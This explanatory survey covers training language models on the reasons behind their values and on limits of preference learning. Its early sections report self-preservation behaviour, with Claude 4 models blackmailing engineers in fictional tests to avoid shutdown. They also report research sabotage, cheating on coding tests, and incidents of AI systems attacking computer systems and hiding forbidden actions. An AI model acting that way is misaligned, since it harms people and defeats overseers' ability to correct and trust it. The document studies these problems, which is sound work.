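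For the traits, the general principles worked only in the largest model, with a jump somewhere between 52 and 175 billion parameters. A model can apply "do what's best for humanity" to a remark about self-replication only if it can work out the connection, and the smaller models of 2023 mostly couldn't. Today's models are much more capable, so this limit probably matters less now. Two of the nine general principles are about whether the AI puts humanity before its own interests, which is a strong hint about power and self-preservation. The experiment may therefore overstate how much a model can derive from a purely general principle.

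More general principles also make a model's behaviour harder to predict. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) draws on Kundu and colleagues' point that a model fills in the meaning of a phrase like "good for humanity" from its training data. This lets the principle cover more situations, but the people who wrote it can't easily tell how the model will apply it until the model is in use.

### When broad principles conflict

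The more situations a principle covers, the more often it will conflict with another principle. To find such conflicts, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other. They took the values from a list of 3,307 that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. One request was about whether an internet company should charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profitability.

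Zhang and colleagues scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). At least two of the twelve models differed meaningfully on over 220,000 requests. Some models favoured the value and others opposed it on more than 70,000 of them. Much of this disagreement is to be expected, because the models came from four companies that train them differently.

A more informative test measured five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own spec. All five broke the spec 5 to 13 times as often on requests that caused high disagreement as on other requests. Many of these requests exposed contradictions in the spec that made it hard or impossible to satisfy every principle. For example, models are meant to assume that users have good intentions but also to restrict dangerous information, and these principles conflict when a researcher asks a risky question.

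Compliance with the spec was itself hard to establish. Three language models judged it, and their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro approved an answer that pushed back against the user because, under the spec, models should behave like a conscientious employee. Claude Sonnet 4 objected that the user had only asked for changes to a text they had supplied, which the spec allows.

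These figures depend partly on the method, because Claude models did most of the scoring and the values came from conversations with Claude. Differences in pretraining can also make models disagree. But the spec's text does contain contradictions, and adding reasons won't necessarily remove them. A spec can explain why trusting users matters and why safety matters without settling which should take priority when somebody asks about a dangerous chemical. To settle that, it needs a reason that compares the two.

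### Showing what to do and explaining why

Li and colleagues put the reasons in documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) also put them in the examples. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down.

The researchers first tried showing the model what to do. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a temptation much like those in the tests. Averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misaligned behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

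They then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction, for example to oppose deception and admit uncertainty about the right course of action, and deleted the instruction before training. In these transcripts, the assistant still resisted the temptation, but it also discussed its ethical reasons. Training on the best version of this data reduced the rate to about 3%.

Another set of examples looked much less like the tests. In these, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer in line with Anthropic's constitution. The assistant has no temptation to resist and no action to take.

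| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Assistant resists a temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Assistant resists and gives ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More transcripts of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Assistant advises users on their dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The transcripts that only show resistance could teach either a general lesson about acting ethically or a narrow one about declining one kind of bait. Training on situations like those in the tests seemed to teach something narrow, because it improved the test scores without reducing misalignment in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5,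 which hadn't had that training. The experimental model trained on advice did best overall in an older version of the audit.

It is less certain that the reasons alone made the difference. Claude produced the advice by drafting each answer and then rewriting it to fit the constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%. Rewriting can improve the advice as well as the reasons for it, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. The extra instruction has a similar problem, because an assistant told to be transparent may do more than decline. In one published transcript, the assistant also plans to document the situation and take its complaint through proper channels.

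Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that follow it. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Some stories narrated the AI character's decision-making, so that a model would train on the character's reasons as well as its actions.

The documents left it partly unclear whom the lesson was about. Models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. A model can evidently learn "Claude behaves well" without learning "I behave well in whatever role I have". The children in the second section faced a similar question when they had to decide whether a norm applied to one group or to everybody.

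### Rewarding good behaviour without explaining it

A model can sometimes improve broadly without being taught the reasons for good behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues describe work at OpenAI that rewards good behaviour and leaves the model to generalise. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations about 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer, which determined the reward.

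The model trained on the traits scored higher than a model given the same amount of ordinary training in 44 of 53 independent tests, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant. In one test conversation, a user who was about to stop taking a benzodiazepine asked only for calm films to watch. The ordinary model listed films. The model trained on the traits warned that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, and then suggested films.

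In another experiment, all the trait conversations were about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and the average gain across all 19 was 11.3 points. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. This resembles emergent misalignment, except that the behaviour that spread beyond the training topic was good.

The effect came from the rewards. Seven of ten representative tests improved significantly when Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded the traits, but none did when they used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness. Some criteria rewarded a kind of explanation, such as stating plainly what risk remains. But the training didn't explain why the traits matter, whereas Li and colleagues' documents would have.

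This generalised much better than Anthropic's transcripts of resisted temptation, but the models, tests and training methods all differed, so any explanation is partly a guess. The choice of situations probably contributed. Jagadeesh and colleagues designed conversations with competing interests or uncertain facts, in which neither refusing nor simply doing as the user asks would earn a high reward. Such conversations discourage several narrow rules at once, including "refuse when in doubt", whereas a transcript in which the assistant turns down an obvious temptation is consistent with most of those rules.

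### Stories that made little difference

Another OpenAI experiment had a much less encouraging result. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, compared three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that behave well, another on the same amount about AIs that behave badly, and the third skipped this stage. The documents came from earlier work by Tice and colleagues and included news articles, lectures and film plots. All three copies then had reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding.

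On multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, the copies scored in the expected order, though with smaller gaps than Tice and colleagues found. The differences mostly disappeared on other tests. In five of seven chat tests, the copy trained on stories about good AIs scored about the same as the copy trained on stories about bad ones. It behaved better than that copy in the blackmail test, but worse in a test of concern for human wellbeing. The three copies had similar average scores on tests in which they acted as agents.

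Copies trained on either set of stories scored at least as high in chat as copies trained on no stories. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment may make the subject more prominent to a model, however the AI in the story behaves. If so, the copies learned the subject of the stories without learning which behaviour to adopt.

The studies used different documents and different training afterwards.

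| | Documents | Later training | Result on unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A spec and the reasons for it | Conversations that follow the spec | Harmful behaviour fell to 5% and 7% |
| Kutasov and colleagues | A constitution, and stories about AIs that follow it | General conversations | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% |
| OpenAI | Stories about AIs that behave well or badly | Mathematics, coding and reasoning | Little consistent effect |

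Reasons alone can't explain the different outcomes, because OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI avoided the alternative. The later training may matter more. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the stories, so its experiment resembles the row of the cheese calculation that has documents but no examples. In that row, the intended value becomes more probable but not the most probable. Li and colleagues likewise found that documents without matching examples had a much smaller effect.

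That can't be the whole explanation either, since Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail by training on documents and then only on general conversations. But their documents described the character the model was supposed to adopt, while OpenAI's described various fictional AIs. OpenAI lists documents that teach a model about its own spec among the kinds still to be tried. Blackmail was also the only chat test on which OpenAI's good stories clearly did better than the bad ones, so the two results conflict less than they first appear to.

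Reinforcement learning might also wash out what a model has learned from documents. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived it, but their tasks rewarded harmless behaviour and so reinforced what the documents taught, which mathematics and coding tasks don't do. An experiment that put both kinds of document through both kinds of later training would show whether the difference in documents or the difference in training matters.

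Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey is judging alignment training in general and doesn't test whether teaching the reasons helps. But Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic has used their methods in every Claude model it has released since Opus 4.5, so Lindsey's December 2026 judgement presumably covers models that had been taught the reasons.

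## How do sparse and noisy feedback make these learners fail?

A learner with a sensible prior can still settle on the wrong level of abstraction. Some of its examples may be mistakes, it may compare our patient with the wrong people, or its assumptions about how she chooses may be false. More data fixes some of these problems but not others, and it makes a few worse.

### Random mistakes

Suppose our patient's answers go against her real preference a fraction $e$ of the time. The learner asks her about two doctors for whom "likes family doctors" and "likes doctors who explain" predict opposite choices. A correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of the true lesson by $(1-e)/e$, and a mistaken one divides them by the same number. On a logarithmic scale, the average evidence from one such comparison is

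$$(1-2e)\,\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

A learner that starts with even odds needs about 3 units ($\ln 20$) to reach odds of 20 to 1. Most comparisons don't separate the two lessons, so the last column assumes that only one in ten does.

| Mistaken answers | Evidence per separating comparison | Separating comparisons needed | Comparisons needed if one in ten separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.65 | 1 | 11 |
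| 20% | 0.83 | 4 | 36 |
| 30% | 0.34 | 9 | 88 |
| 40% | 0.08 | 37 | 370 |

A learner can overcome this kind of noise with enough data if the error rate is below 50%, but it will stay close to its prior when it has only a handful of noisy choices.

A person's mistakes can also lead a learner to infer too narrow a preference. Suppose a patient chooses between doctors ten times and picks the one who explains every time except once, on the only Friday. "Likes doctors who explain, except on Fridays" fits all ten choices. If the learner assumes that people make mistakes 1% of the time, the Friday choice favours the exception by 99 to 1. If it assumes 20%, the ratio is only 4 to 1. With starting odds of 20 to 1 against the exception, the learner would end at about 5 to 1 for it in the first case and 5 to 1 against it in the second.

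*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests a realistic error rate of about 0.2. People compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, and ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. Those ten preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If each judgment independently goes against a fixed preference with probability $e$, two judgments match with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, which is 0.68 when $e = 0.2$. The same calculation gives about 0.15 for pairs where they had first called one answer much better, and 0.29 where they had called it slightly better. These rates may be a little high, because a switch to "about the same" counted as a change.

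### Disagreement is not the same as error

People often disagree about the same pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in one collection of human judgements and 24% in another. In *SocialArena* (2026), three people choosing among four labels all agreed on 39% of items, and in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five judges all agreed on about 25%. Full agreement becomes rarer with more judges, which partly explains why *TaP* (2025) reported nearly 80% agreement between pairs of people.

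Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request influenced over three quarters of the disagreements. Many of these disagreements reflect taste, so the figures are not error rates.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that a learner with only anonymous answers can't tell whether people are guessing or have firm but opposing preferences. If half of all answers favour option A, everybody may be guessing, or half the people may firmly prefer A and the other half B, and collecting more anonymous answers wouldn't show which. Asking the same people twice would, because only those who guess would change their answers. In general, how much more people disagree with each other than with their own earlier answers measures how much of the disagreement is stable. Some people may also have no preference and pick an option only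 because they have to, which a learner can discover by letting them decline to choose.

### What noise does to reward models

Reward models can tolerate a lot of random error in their training labels. The model in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) scored 0.80 on the RewardBench benchmark when a quarter of its training labels were randomised, which is close to its score with clean labels. It scored 0.76 when half were randomised. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the scaling trend found with clean labels persisted when 34% of 300,000 labels were wrong, though it may take more comparisons to appear clearly.

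A learner that knows the error rate can also correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for this. If $L$ is the model's error when we take a label at face value and $L'$ its error when we reverse the label, training uses

$$\frac{(1-e)\,L - e\,L'}{1-2e}$$

On average, the corrected error equals the error the model would have on correct labels. But dividing by $1-2e$ magnifies its random variation, so the correction doesn't remove the need for more data.

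The correction also assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, whereas people probably make more mistakes on close calls. Wu tested how much this matters by reversing 30% of a reward model's training labels. Reversing labels on the clearest pairs left most of what the model had learned intact, but reversing them on the closest pairs erased nearly all of it. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes that the learner estimate each pair's probability of error from its content.

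Developers could easily miss such damage. When Wu reversed 10% of labels at random, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers is a more sensitive measure. For a small model, this gap halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, and for a larger one when about 33% were wrong, while accuracy changed much less.

Errors in the same direction don't average out. Ghafouri and colleagues studied harm ratings and found that people with less consistent ratings also rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points out of 100 on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 19% of prompts. Part of this gap in ratings may come from the scale, since somebody who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if the bias is real, hiring more raters of the same kind would make the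 average more precise without removing the bias.

### People who are unlike their group

Partial pooling, which mixes a person's own data with the group's, can get even the direction of a preference wrong. Suppose a positive weight means that a patient wants to make the decisions and a negative one that she wants the doctor to. The group average is +1, but our patient's true weight is −1, and her two observations average exactly −1. With the variances from the earlier example, the group gets a weight of 0.67, so the estimate is

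$$0.67 \times 1 + 0.33 \times (-1) = +0.33$$

The assistant will therefore send her to doctors who leave the decisions to her, which she wants to avoid. Data from more patients like the others will only make the learner's estimate of the group average more precise. More data from her will help, but she has to supply more than four observations before the estimate turns negative.

Part of the problem is that the formula assumes a single bell curve. Suppose there are two kinds of patient instead, 80% with a weight of +1.5 and 20% with a weight of −1. This population has the same mean and variance as the bell curve. The table compares a learner that assumes the bell curve with one that uses the true two-group distribution, when our patient's observations keep averaging −1.

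| Observations from her | Estimate with one bell curve | Estimate with two kinds | Probability that she is in the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.33 | +0.14 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.63 | 0.85 |
| 10 | −0.43 | −1.00 | 0.998 |

After two observations, the second learner's average estimate is still slightly positive, but the learner already assigns a probability above one half to her being in the minority. That is a good reason to ask another question before recommending anybody.

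Learners can predict a minority's preferences badly. In one test, *PAFO* gave 15% of users one of three uncommon tastes. A shared reward model predicted 79% of the majority's choices and 31% of the minority's. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the model was evidently applying the majority's tastes to everyone. Two methods designed for personalisation scored only 31% and 34% on the minority.

*PAFO*'s remedy is to train a specialised reward model for each group, then train a single model to reproduce the scores of the specialised model that fits each example. This raised accuracy to 74% for the minority and kept it at 79% for the majority. Simpler methods achieved most of the gain. Giving minority examples more weight produced 73% for the minority and 76% for the majority, and learning a separate representation of each user produced 70% and 78%. *PAFO*'s method requires group labels during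 training, but not afterwards.

Mixture models don't always predict real people's choices better. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, compared models of 98 shoppers' yogurt purchases. A model that gave every shopper the same preferences correctly predicted 48% of later purchases, and a hierarchical model in which shoppers' preferences followed a single bell curve predicted 74.5%. Two models that allowed several groups of shoppers did slightly worse, at 73.5%.

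The best result, 77%, came from TabPFN, a network pretrained on artificial data tables that predicts from examples without further training. Its advantage came from shoppers with 11 to 40 recorded purchases. Liu and Zhang think pooling most distorts the estimates for unusual shoppers in this range. Five shoppers accounted for about 91% of the difference between TabPFN and the hierarchical model in the log probability they gave to the brands people bought. For the typical shopper, the hierarchical model predicted as many purchases correctly as TabPFN did.

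Another remedy is to pull each estimate towards similar cases instead of the overall average. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) does this for website experiments, using what is known about each experiment to choose the value its estimate is pulled towards. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) describes a version for medicine that first clusters groups of patients by how they responded, then pools only within each cluster. Both need enough cases to tell which ones are similar.

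### Too few people or tasks

A hierarchical learner has to estimate how much people differ, and this estimate can easily be wrong when it is based on only a few people. In the earlier example, noise accounted for 2 of the 3 units of variance in patients' averages. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, the measured variance will fall below 2 by chance 35% of the time with six patients, 14% with 20, and 0.4% with 100. When it does, a learner that relies on this estimate alone will conclude that patients don't differ and ignore each patient's own ratings.

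A full hierarchical model avoids such an extreme conclusion by putting a prior on the variation between people, but with few people that prior largely determines the result. *Response rate estimation in single-stage basket trials* (2025) compares ways of analysing trials that give one drug to several groups of patients. With six groups, a standard hierarchical model had small errors when the groups responded similarly. But when their responses differed, it still pulled estimates strongly towards the overall average, and its error grew relative to the alternatives. A calibrated version described in *Externally Controlled Trials* uses simulations to set in advance how much less to pool as the groups' results diverge.

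The prior on the group average matters too. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) shows that a narrow prior pulls the estimated average, and with it every group's estimate, towards the prior's centre. Suppose six patients' ratings average 6, but the designer's prior has a mean of 5 and a variance of 0.5. The six patients' average also has a variance of 0.5, so the learner estimates the group average as 5.5. With two ratings per patient, that error of 0.5 lowers each patient's estimate by 0.33. With 600 patients, the learner would estimate the average as 5.99. Adding people fixes both problems, but collecting more ratings from the same six helps less because the learner still has only six people from whom to judge the rest.

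In meta-learning, a network trained on tasks that are too similar or too few may not learn to use examples. Suppose each patient in the training data answered questions about a different clinic. The network can identify each patient by the clinic and memorise her preferences, so it can predict her held-out choices without using her five examples. Training then doesn't reward learning from examples, and a new patient's choices will barely affect the network's predictions. The remedy is to include people who answer the same questions differently. If two patients always give opposite answers to a question, a network that ignores their examples can be right only half the time.

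One of *PAFO*'s comparisons may show something similar. On a second data set, the shared model predicted 57% of the choices of users with uncommon preferences, while a meta-learning method called GPO predicted only 34%. A learner that made good use of those users' examples should have beaten the shared model. *PAFO* doesn't establish why GPO didn't. Swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the examples, as in the test described earlier, would be a direct check.

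Training on many tasks is not enough if they are the wrong kind. TabPFN was trained on huge numbers of artificial tables, but not on yogurt purchases. For shoppers with five to ten recorded purchases, an older version of TabPFN correctly predicted 53% of later purchases. After further training on all the shoppers' past choices, it predicted 65%, about the same as the hierarchical model's 62%.

### A wrong model of how people choose

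Suppose our patient prefers an hour of painful physiotherapy to an hour of rest because she expects to walk better afterwards. The pain is worth −2 to her and the expected benefit +5, so physiotherapy scores 3 higher than rest and she chooses it 95% of the time. If the assistant assumes that she judges only what happens during the hour, it has to explain the choice by giving pain a score of +3. More choices like this will make the assistant more confident that she enjoys pain.

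Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, found this mistake in a common way of training robots, in which people compare short clips of behaviour. Most methods assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because it contains no damage, yet most people would prefer the second.

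Knox and colleagues suggest that people choose between clips of behaviour by judging how far each falls short of the best possible decisions, a quantity called regret. They prove that unlimited choices made this way are enough to recover a reward function that leads to the right behaviour. In several situations, choices based on total reward do not guarantee this. The regret model also predicted people's real choices better than the total-reward model in a simple simulated world, and the rewards learned with it led to behaviour that suited people better.

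Learning from regret has its own weakness, because it relies on people being right about what will happen next. If the assistant knows that physiotherapy doesn't work, it will assume that our patient knows this too and conclude once again that she likes physiotherapy for its own sake. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose that the learner estimate both what a person values within a clip and what the person expects to follow. They prove that, under two assumptions about how people's preferences fit together, this recovers the person's goals even when the expectations are wrong.

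People can also be mistaken about what they watched. In an early experiment, people gave a simulated robot hand good marks for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, point out that a learner that modeled this mistake could attribute the good marks to grasping instead of hovering. They show that some ambiguity about people's values remains unless their beliefs about what they saw vary enough to separate all the features they care about. The method is still theoretical, and it requires a good model of people's beliefs.

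A small error in the choice model can have a large effect when two features nearly always occur together. Suppose our patient cares only about explaining, with a weight of 2. Some of the doctors who explain practise only family medicine, and others spend a tenth of their time on sports medicine. She would choose either kind over a brisk specialist 88% of the time. But the booking page lists the second kind lower down, and this reduces the figure for them to 86%. A learner whose model ignores the position on the page converts these percentages into scores and solves

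$$w_E + w_F = 2.0, \qquad w_E + 0.9\,w_F = 1.8$$

The solution is $w_F = 2$ and $w_E = 0$. Because of an error of two percentage points, the learner concludes that a patient who cares only about explanations cares only about family medicine. With a few dozen choices, random variation would hide a difference this small and the prior would limit the error in the weights, but with hundreds of thousands, the learner would put almost all its probability on the wrong answer. Comparing a specialist who explains with a brisk family doctor would be much safer, because the two lessons predict scores that are 4 apart, so an error of 0.2 hardly matters.

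Some preferences don't show up in pairwise comparisons of single cases. A patient might want at least one of her doctors to speak Breton but not mind which, so what she wants from one doctor depends on the others. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study preferences of this kind about decision rules, such as a wish that a rule not harm one group disproportionately. They prove that the most strongly interdependent of these can't be detected from choices about single cases. More comparisons therefore don't help, even if the learner allows for such a preference, and it has to ask about the rule as a whole instead.

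Flanigan and Si also consider people whose priorities conflict so strongly that a forced answer is more or less arbitrary. In their simulations, letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions the learner needed.

### Hidden context

A patient's preferences may depend on circumstances that the data don't include. Suppose one doctor shares decisions with the patient, which is always worth 5 to her. Another leaves decisions to her, which is worth 6 at a routine visit but 0 in an emergency. If 60% of the comparisons between them concern routine visits and the rest concern emergencies, she prefers the second doctor in 60% of them, so the reward model scores that doctor higher. Yet the second doctor is worth only 3.6 to her on average, compared with 5 for the first. More labels would make the 60% estimate more precise but wouldn't change the ranking.

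*Preference Learning in Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes the general result, from work led by Cassidy Laidlaw and Anand Siththaranjan. When labels depend on hidden context, preference learning in effect ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how many alternatives it beats. Because the count ignores how much better or worse an option is, its ranking sometimes differs from the ranking by average value, as with the two doctors.

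Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each option instead of one number. A wide range suggests that something important is missing from the data. They tested this on labels from people who had judged either the helpfulness or the harmlessness of answers, without telling the model which. The range was wider for answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a chatbot's safety training by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. A wide range doesn't show what context is missing, so someone still has to look at the data and record it.

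Ordinary reward models give no such warning. If half the users prefer a formal answer and half a casual one, a shared model should score the two about equally. Lee and colleagues note that this satisfies neither group. In practice, the models often favour one answer. Zhang and colleagues found that they did so about as strongly when people's preferences diverged as when people agreed, even after training on every person's label instead of the majority's. Models that predicted a range of scores distinguished the two cases better.

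### Features that go together

Reward models can also learn to reward something that merely accompanies good answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared chatbot answers that used a user's stored personal details with answers that didn't. Under ordinary instructions, users preferred the personalised answer 39% of the time and the other answer 42% of the time, and the rest were ties. Existing reward models and a language model acting as judge chose the personalised answers much more often than users did. They predicted users' clear preferences only about 59% of the time, little better than always guessing the more common choice. The models may favour personalised answers because personal details usually accompany helpful answers in their training data.

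A much smaller model, trained on fewer than 300 clear choices, predicted 73%. It used about a dozen features, including whether the personal details were relevant and whether the answer made unwarranted assumptions about the user. In this case, a few hundred comparisons that varied the right feature helped more than existing models' much broader training.

Noise can strengthen a reward model's reliance on such features. In Wu's experiments, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when Wu reversed half the labels, which left no information in them. Wu then used the model trained on those labels to pick the best of up to 64 answers. The scores it gave its picks rose steadily with the number of answers, but a model trained on clean labels rated those picks no higher than randomly chosen answers.

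## Is there one correct level at which to describe what a person wants?

The last section called a level "wrong", which assumes that another level is right. This assumption is easy to accept when a new choice can show which description is right. If our patient picks a cardiologist who explains things over a brisk family doctor, "she likes family doctors" was probably a mistake. The assumption is harder to accept when several descriptions predict all her choices equally well, or when she has no settled preference about the situation. Researchers disagree about whether the learner has anything to discover in these cases.

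### Wants depend on a description

Charlie Steiner argues in *The AI is the model*, an essay on the AI alignment forums, that no description of a person's wants is uniquely true. Physically, a person is a collection of atoms, and a complete list of the atoms' positions would not include any wants. Wants appear only in a more abstract description, such as "Charlie wants to go to the gym", which must also include a gym and the act of going there. So a learner that models someone's wants has to model the world in roughly the same categories that person uses. Many descriptions of a person can include wants, and Steiner sees no hidden set of real preferences to check them against.

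*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) finds that people who watch someone act reason about the concepts that person is using. It also shows formally that a learner that ignores those concepts can get the person's values systematically wrong. For example, if our patient thinks of everyone in a white coat as a doctor, an assistant that distinguishes doctors from nurses could infer that she prefers nurses from choices she made without noticing the difference.

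A learner trained only to predict behaviour may not stay at a level that includes wants. Steiner expects that, with enough data and computing power, it will drift towards more detailed descriptions. A model of the patient's nerves and muscles could predict her movements better than "she likes doctors who explain". One commenter objected that a learner with such a model could surely express her values in terms of nerves and muscles. Steiner replied that the two descriptions generalise differently. Someone who wants to be healthy and someone who wants every organ to stay as it is may make the same choices today but would disagree about replacing a healthy heart with a better artificial one.

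This drift requires a lot of data. With five choices, the marginal likelihood usually penalises a very detailed model too heavily for it to be selected. The neural network trained on the Moral Machine data also needed a large number of decisions before it outperformed simpler models. The problem is more likely to affect a large model trained on millions of people's records.

The best level for predicting people may also differ from the best level for helping them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an "intentional stance", in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Stuart Armstrong contrasts this with a "preference stance", whose purpose is to work out what people want so that somebody can satisfy it.

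Even if no level is uniquely right, some can be better than others. Steiner rejects the most detailed description, in which people wanted whatever they did. Steiner instead judges a description by how people would like to be modelled, which a learner has to infer from what they say and do. But the learner needs some model of a person before it can make that inference, and Steiner accepts that the result depends partly on which model it starts with.

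### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner can't work out what a person wants by choosing the simplest description that fits the person's behaviour. They divide a person into a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Together these produce the policy $\pi = p(R)$, the person's choice in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner already knows the whole policy, so more observations can't help.

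Here are five accounts of our patient that fit every choice she will ever make:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Doctors who explain | Sensibly, apart from some human biases |
| Nothing | By following a fixed set of habits |
| To do exactly what she does on each occasion | Perfectly |
| Not to do what she does on each occasion | By always picking what she wants least |
| To avoid doctors who explain | As in the sensible account, but with every want reversed |

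Any account has to contain enough information to reproduce her choices. The three accounts in the middle add very little to that, so they are close to the shortest possible. The sensible account also has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it applies. For example, anchoring bias makes irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The last account is about as complex as the sensible one, because it only adds two minus signs. The reversed planner is defined by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$, so applying it to the reversed reward $-R$ gives $p(R)$ again.

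On the narrowest account, she wants exactly what she does, so nothing she does can be a mistake. Choosing a level therefore includes deciding what counts as a mistake, as with the patient's one odd choice on a Friday in the last section.

The argument isn't a complete proof, because it depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language for measuring simplicity, and Armstrong and Mindermann give only informal reasons to think the sensible account is more complex than its rivals. A critic suggested that the shortest program that reproduces a person's choices may contain the person's wants and planner, since the wants and planner produced those choices. A search for simple accounts would then find the sensible one first. Armstrong replied that the sensible account must also identify the person's biases, and that nobody has found a simple way to derive the biases from behaviour.

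Even if the critic is right, that doesn't rule out the reversed account, because it has the same parts as the sensible one. If two physical theories always make the same predictions, we can use either without practical trouble, as Armstrong explains in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. But an assistant that adopted the reversed account would try to give our patient the doctors she likes least.

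Preference learning avoids this problem by making assumptions about people. The logistic formula, for example, assumes that people usually choose the option they like more, which excludes the reversed account. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that they can't be learned from observation alone. People often agree about what somebody else wants, so they must share some of these assumptions. But they don't share all of them. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices violate standard decision theory, participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

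*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and memory. A patient who picks the first acceptable doctor from a long alphabetical list may be saving effort, not expressing a preference for surnames that begin with A. The assumption also makes it implausible that she wants the opposite of what she chooses, because she would have to put careful thought into getting what she doesn't want. It is still a normative assumption, though a more plausible one than perfect rationality.

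*Human values and cyclical preferences*, a set of working notes by three people, informally proposes that the learner choose a level by discarding any at which known biases disappear. This test is meant to rule out very detailed descriptions, which make everyone look rational. For example, people often pay about as much to save a few birds as to save many. This looks inconsistent if they want to save as many birds as possible, but not if they want the most pleasure from saving birds for the least money. Most researchers consider this behavior a bias, so the notes reject the second description as too specific.

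The test is weak because a list of biases already contains judgements about what people really want. Somebody who thinks donors are buying a warm feeling won't agree that the donors are making a mistake. The test also only rules out descriptions that are too specific. A description that is too general produces extra inconsistencies, so it can pass. Five choices would also rarely reveal a patient's biases.

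### Combining partial preferences

Armstrong responds by looking for preferences in people's mental models as well as in their behaviour. A partial preference compares two situations that differ in only one respect, such as being rich or poor. The person's mental model at the time of the comparison sets the level of abstraction. For example, someone who thinks "I don't want to go down that alley, because someone might mug me" has a preference about alleys and muggers, and the learner doesn't have to translate it immediately into a theory of safety.

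The learner then sorts these preferences into those about the world, those about the kind of person one wants to be, and meta-preferences, which are about one's own preferences. It works from the top down, letting meta-preferences change the weights of those below them, and adds up the results. For example, our patient may have a preference with weight 3 for letting the doctor decide when she is frightened, and one with weight 2 for deciding herself. With these weights, the doctor decides. If she also doesn't want fear to run her life, that meta-preference might reduce the first weight to 1, in which case she would decide herself.

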